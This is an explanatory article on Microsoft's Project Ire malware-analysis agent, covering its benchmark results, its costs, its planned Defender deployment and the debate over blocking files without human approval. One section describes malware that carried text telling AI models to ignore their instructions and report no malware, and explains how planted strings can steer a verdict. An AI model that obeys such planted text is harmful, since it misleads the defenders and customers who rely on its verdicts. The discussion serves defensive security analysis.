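| CyberSOCEval (Deason and colleagues, 2025) | A sandbox report on known malware | Answers to multiple-choice questions | 23–34% of questions fully correct |
| SRE-Bench, unrestricted (Spence and colleagues, 2026) | A binary and analysis tools | Working solutions to six tasks | 88.0% of binaries solved by GPT-6 Astra |

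SRE-Bench also has an automatic check, which malware classification lacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once when given four attempts at each. But on 69 of the 262 binaries, some attempts succeeded and others failed, and telling them apart required the benchmark's private grader. Spence and colleagues describe choosing the right attempt without a grader as an open problem. Running Ire four times on a suspicious file would raise the same problem whenever the verdicts disagreed.

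Microsoft has not disclosed what Ire costs to run, but the benchmark gives a rough idea. In the public test, GPT-6 Astra averaged $13.50 and 18 minutes per binary. At that price, 4,000 files would cost about $54,000. Ire could cost less, since a verdict might need less work than six reverse-engineering tasks and Ire may use cheaper models.

If Microsoft has adopted better models, Ire's recall has probably improved, but no published test measures by how much. Repeating the hard-target test on the original files would not be enough, because newer models may have been trained on reports about that malware published since. A fair test would need new files, labelled by experts who had not seen Ire's verdicts.

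## Use in Defender and the dispute over acting without a human

Microsoft has planned since August 2025 to use Ire inside its Defender organisation, but hasn't announced that it has started doing so. It also hasn't published a case in which Ire blocked a file on a customer's computer without a person's approval.

### Binary Analyzer

In its announcement of 5 August 2025, Microsoft wrote that the Defender organisation would use the prototype as Binary Analyzer, to detect threats and classify software. It gave no date and didn't say whether Binary Analyzer would be a tool for its own analysts or part of the product that customers run. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) reported a plan to integrate Ire into Microsoft Defender. A subheading in Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* presented Ire as available to Microsoft's customers, but the text below it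 mentions only the plan to use Ire inside the Defender organisation.

In early June 2026, Microsoft's project page for Ire did not mention Binary Analyzer. By mid-August, Microsoft had rewritten the page to state that Ire "will ship as Binary Analyzer" inside the Defender organisation. "Ship" suggests a finished tool more than the 2025 wording did, but Microsoft was still using the future tense a year after the announcement. As of early December 2026, Microsoft appears to have published no later statement and no documentation for a product of that name. It may already use Ire internally without having said so.

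Microsoft also said in its 2025 announcement that its long-term aim is to detect new malware "directly in memory, at scale". This could catch packed programs and malware that is never saved as an ordinary file on disk. But on a customer's computer, the malware would already be running during the analysis, leaving little time for an expert to review the verdict.

Cost is another obstacle. Defender's products scan more than a billion devices a month. If each analysis cost $13.50, GPT-6 Astra's average per binary in SRE-Bench, analyzing one program per device each month would cost more than $13 billion a month. Microsoft would have to make the analysis far cheaper or reserve it for a tiny share of programs.

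Microsoft has meanwhile released other security agents. In July 2026, *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2026) introduced Project Perception, a system of AI agents that search a customer's network for weaknesses, investigate attacks and coordinate repairs. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) announced its general release on 17 November as Microsoft Perception. The release covered four defensive agents and a Recon Agent, while integrations and a feature for shielding vulnerabilities were still in preview, according to *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026).

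Like Ire, Perception's Triage Agent reaches a verdict and explains its reasoning, but it sorts alerts from security products, while Ire reverse-engineers programs. Microsoft doesn't appear to have publicly linked Perception with Ire or Binary Analyzer, so Perception's release is not evidence that either is in use.

### The conviction case

The best evidence that Ire's work has reached customers is one sentence in the 2025 announcement. Microsoft wrote that Ire was the first reverse engineer at the company, "human or machine", to author a conviction case for a particular malware sample, and that Defender had since identified and blocked the sample. A conviction case is Microsoft's term for a finding strong enough to justify blocking a file automatically. The sample came from an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled attacker, often linked to a state, who tries to stay inside a network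 for a long time.

Microsoft's claim that Ire was the first to make such a case covers only "a specific" sample of APT malware, not APT malware in general. Ire's success would be impressive if human experts had already tried and failed with that file. If nobody else had looked at it, the analysis would still be sound and useful, but being first would be less remarkable. Microsoft doesn't say which happened. It also doesn't identify the file or the group behind it, so outsiders can't check the case.

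ITPro widened the claim by writing that Ire had built a case against an APT malware "strain". A strain can include many different files, and blocking one of them doesn't necessarily stop the others.

Microsoft also doesn't explain how Defender came to block the file after Ire's finding. An expert may have read and approved the report, or Defender may have acted on the finding automatically. Defender's other tools may even have identified the file separately, since Microsoft says only that the block came later.

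On its August 2026 project page, Microsoft wrote of "conviction cases" against several APT samples and no longer mentioned being first. It didn't say how many cases there were. It said the detections were strong enough to justify blocking the files, but didn't say that Defender had blocked them all.

About one in nine of Ire's verdicts of malicious in the hard-target test was wrong, which would be far too many errors for automatic blocking. A conviction case therefore presumably requires more than an ordinary verdict of malicious, and someone or something must select the verdicts that are safe to act on. If human experts select them, the conviction cases show that Ire can build a convincing argument, but not that it can identify which of its arguments are reliable.

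### Three kinds of autonomy

Microsoft calls Ire autonomous, which could mean any of three things:

- Ire analyses a file alone, choosing which functions to read and which tools to use.
- Ire issues a verdict alone, without a person checking it first.
- Ire blocks files on customers' machines alone, so that a program stops working before anyone has reviewed the verdict.

The published evidence covers analysis and verdicts, which Ire handled without help in both the hard-target test and the LOTUSLITE case. Microsoft has published nothing comparable about blocking. It has not given an error rate for blocking, the number of files blocked or an explanation of how a customer could get a harmless program released.

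Descriptions of Ire can sound contradictory if they don't separate autonomous analysis from autonomous action. One commentator, in an article reposted by the security site CISO2CISO, described a shift to "fully autonomous approaches, while still maintaining a human in the loop". Both parts of that description can be true if Ire analyses and judges files alone and a person decides what to do about the verdict.

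Agents in Microsoft's Project Perception can begin an investigation before an analyst opens the alert, and they can recommend isolating a device, but Microsoft says that security teams "approve critical actions". In *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, Montenegro (2026), an analyst at Futurum Group, saw the need for approval as the product's main constraint, because most of the value of such a system comes from acting autonomously. Montenegro was writing about Perception, not Ire.

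Microsoft has described a similar role for Ire, writing after the driver test that the low false positive rate suggested clear potential for use "alongside expert reverse engineering reviews". This description is more cautious than the word "autonomous" implies, so Microsoft and those who want human review may not disagree much for now.

Defender, like other antivirus products, already blocks many files automatically. The dispute is over whether a language model's interpretation of a program should be enough to block it.

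### Arguments for more autonomy

The first reason to let Ire act without a human is the volume of work. Microsoft says its experts are overloaded. If they have to approve every verdict, their number will still limit how many files the company can handle. Manish Rawat of the research firm TechInsights, quoted in CISO2CISO's repost, predicted that Ire would reduce alert fatigue and triage time, and contrasted it with established products that rely partly on human validation. Microsoft hasn't published how much time Ire saves.

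Some of that saving is possible even if people still make the final decision. An expert who starts from Ire's report can go straight to the functions that matter instead of searching the whole program. Microsoft makes a similar case for Perception. It says Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. A security architect at TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company that uses the agent, called its work a "helpful foundation" for deciding what to do next.

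Human review may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A tired analyst with a long queue might approve Ire's reports without checking the code, and different analysts may judge the same file differently. In June 2026, Microsoft wrote that Ire makes large-scale detection "faster & more consistent", but it has published no test of whether Ire reaches the same verdict when it analyses the same file twice. The LOTUSLITE verdict came from a single run. Consistency can also make errors worse, because a flaw in Ire could lead it to misjudge every file of the same kind rather than the one file a tired analyst may get wrong.

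Attackers' use of AI gives defenders less time to respond. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes a financially motivated group, Storm-3358, that began targeting financial organisations in October 2026 with ARTEX, a framework of AI agents for carrying out attacks. In the Perception announcement, Microsoft said that a campaign using the EvilTokens phishing kit took about 14 days, while comparable activity a year later took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. If a malware attack moved that quickly, an expert's approval of a verdict the next day would come too late.

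But phishing tricks people into giving attackers access and doesn't need a malicious program, so this comparison doesn't show that file analysis is the bottleneck. Microsoft also used the comparison to promote a product. Faster attacks don't necessarily require permanent automatic blocks. Defender could briefly hold a suspicious program while an expert reviews Ire's evidence, but this would help only if an expert was available.

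Experts would also get some decisions wrong, as they did in the disagreements with Ire that Microsoft's Mike Walker described. If the expert's opinion had been final in those cases, review would have replaced a correct verdict with a mistaken one. Without a count of the cases where the expert was right and Ire was wrong, it's impossible to say whether review would do more good than harm. Walker's lesson was that Microsoft could use the "complementary strengths of both humans and AI", for instance by treating a disagreement as a reason to look at the file again. He didn't conclude that Ire should replace the experts.

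### Arguments for human approval

Some early doubts about Ire concerned its ability. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils Project Ire, an autonomous AI agent that identifies malware* (2025) argued that human reviewers have a creativity and adaptability that AI struggles to match. The article gave no evidence for this, and models have since become much better at reverse engineering. Axios's narrower point has held up better. It said that AI has difficulty judging a program's intent when its behaviour could be either legitimate or malicious. The newest models do very well on SRE-Bench, but the benchmark doesn't test that kind of judgment.

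#### False alarms at scale

When Ire wrongly flags a file in an analyst's queue, the analyst loses some time, but if Defender blocked the file automatically, the mistake would affect every customer who used the program. Blocking a harmless driver could disable hardware or even stop a computer from starting. Among ordinary files, most of Ire's flags could be false alarms because malware is rare.

Security products have caused widespread damage before. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update contained data that CrowdStrike's software couldn't process. The crash involved neither AI nor a false alarm, but it shows how far a single mistake can spread when a security product updates automatically. A closer precedent is from April 2010, when an update caused McAfee's antivirus software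 to flag a Windows system file as a virus, which left many computers restarting repeatedly. That mistake came from a conventional antivirus signature, so such failures can happen without AI.

Microsoft could reduce the risk without requiring approval for every block. It could exempt widely used programs, apply each block to a few machines first, and reverse it quickly if customers report problems. CrowdStrike promised to release its updates in stages after the 2024 outage. Limiting automatic blocks to rare files would still cover much targeted malware, which attackers send to few victims. But a company's in-house software is also rare, and blocking it could halt that company's work. Microsoft hasn't said which of these safeguards, if any, it would use with Ire.

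#### Text planted to mislead the model

Ire reads names and text that the malware's author wrote, so an attacker can try to influence its verdict. *In the Wild*, by the security company Check Point (2025), describes a malware prototype with a message telling AI models to ignore their instructions and report that they had found no malware. The message failed against the models Check Point tested. A better-written one might succeed, and attackers can keep trying against any model they have access to.

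Microsoft acknowledges that "suggestive strings can steer the verdict". Its LOTUSLITE sample contained the name of a known espionage group, but Ire still described the program by its behaviour. This is weak evidence that Ire can resist manipulation, because the name made a malicious file look more suspicious. Microsoft hasn't published a proper test, which would put reassuring text in malware and incriminating text in harmless programs, then measure how often the verdict changed.

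The damage from text planted in a file to mislead Ire depends on what Microsoft does with the verdict. If the text leads Ire to call a malicious file benign but the file stays in the experts' queue, the attacker gains little, because the file would have waited there without Ire too. If Microsoft instead releases the file based on Ire's verdict, the malware gets past the last check. With automatic blocking, an attacker who could slip incriminating text into a legitimate program might get Defender to block it for everyone.

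Requiring a human to approve blocks therefore protects only against false positives. To catch missed malware, experts would also have to keep checking the files that Ire calls benign, which made up most of the hard-target files and included most of the malware.

#### The lack of outside testing

Microsoft produced all the published test results for Ire. Its 2025 announcement thanks five people for their "independent review of the system", but introduces them as "additional developers" who contributed to the results. In June 2026, Microsoft's project page included one of them, Bob Fleck, in its list of people. An internal review can find errors, but it is less independent than a test by an outside organisation using its own files.

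Outsiders can check Ire's reasoning in its public report on the LOTUSLITE sample, but one report isn't enough to measure its error rate. Microsoft has good reason to restrict access to Ire, since malware authors could use it to test their programs before releasing them. Microsoft could still let a trusted laboratory measure the error rate.

ITPro has reported that security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to set clear boundaries for AI agents. The advice would apply to an agent with the power to block software on customers' computers, though the agencies weren't commenting on Ire.

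Microsoft could gather the missing evidence without putting customers at risk. It could run Ire alongside Defender for several months, record which files Ire would have blocked, and have experts judge those files without seeing Ire's verdicts. The share of those files that were harmless, and the number of computers that used the harmless ones, would show how much damage automatic blocking would have done. Microsoft may already have done this privately, but it hasn't published the results.
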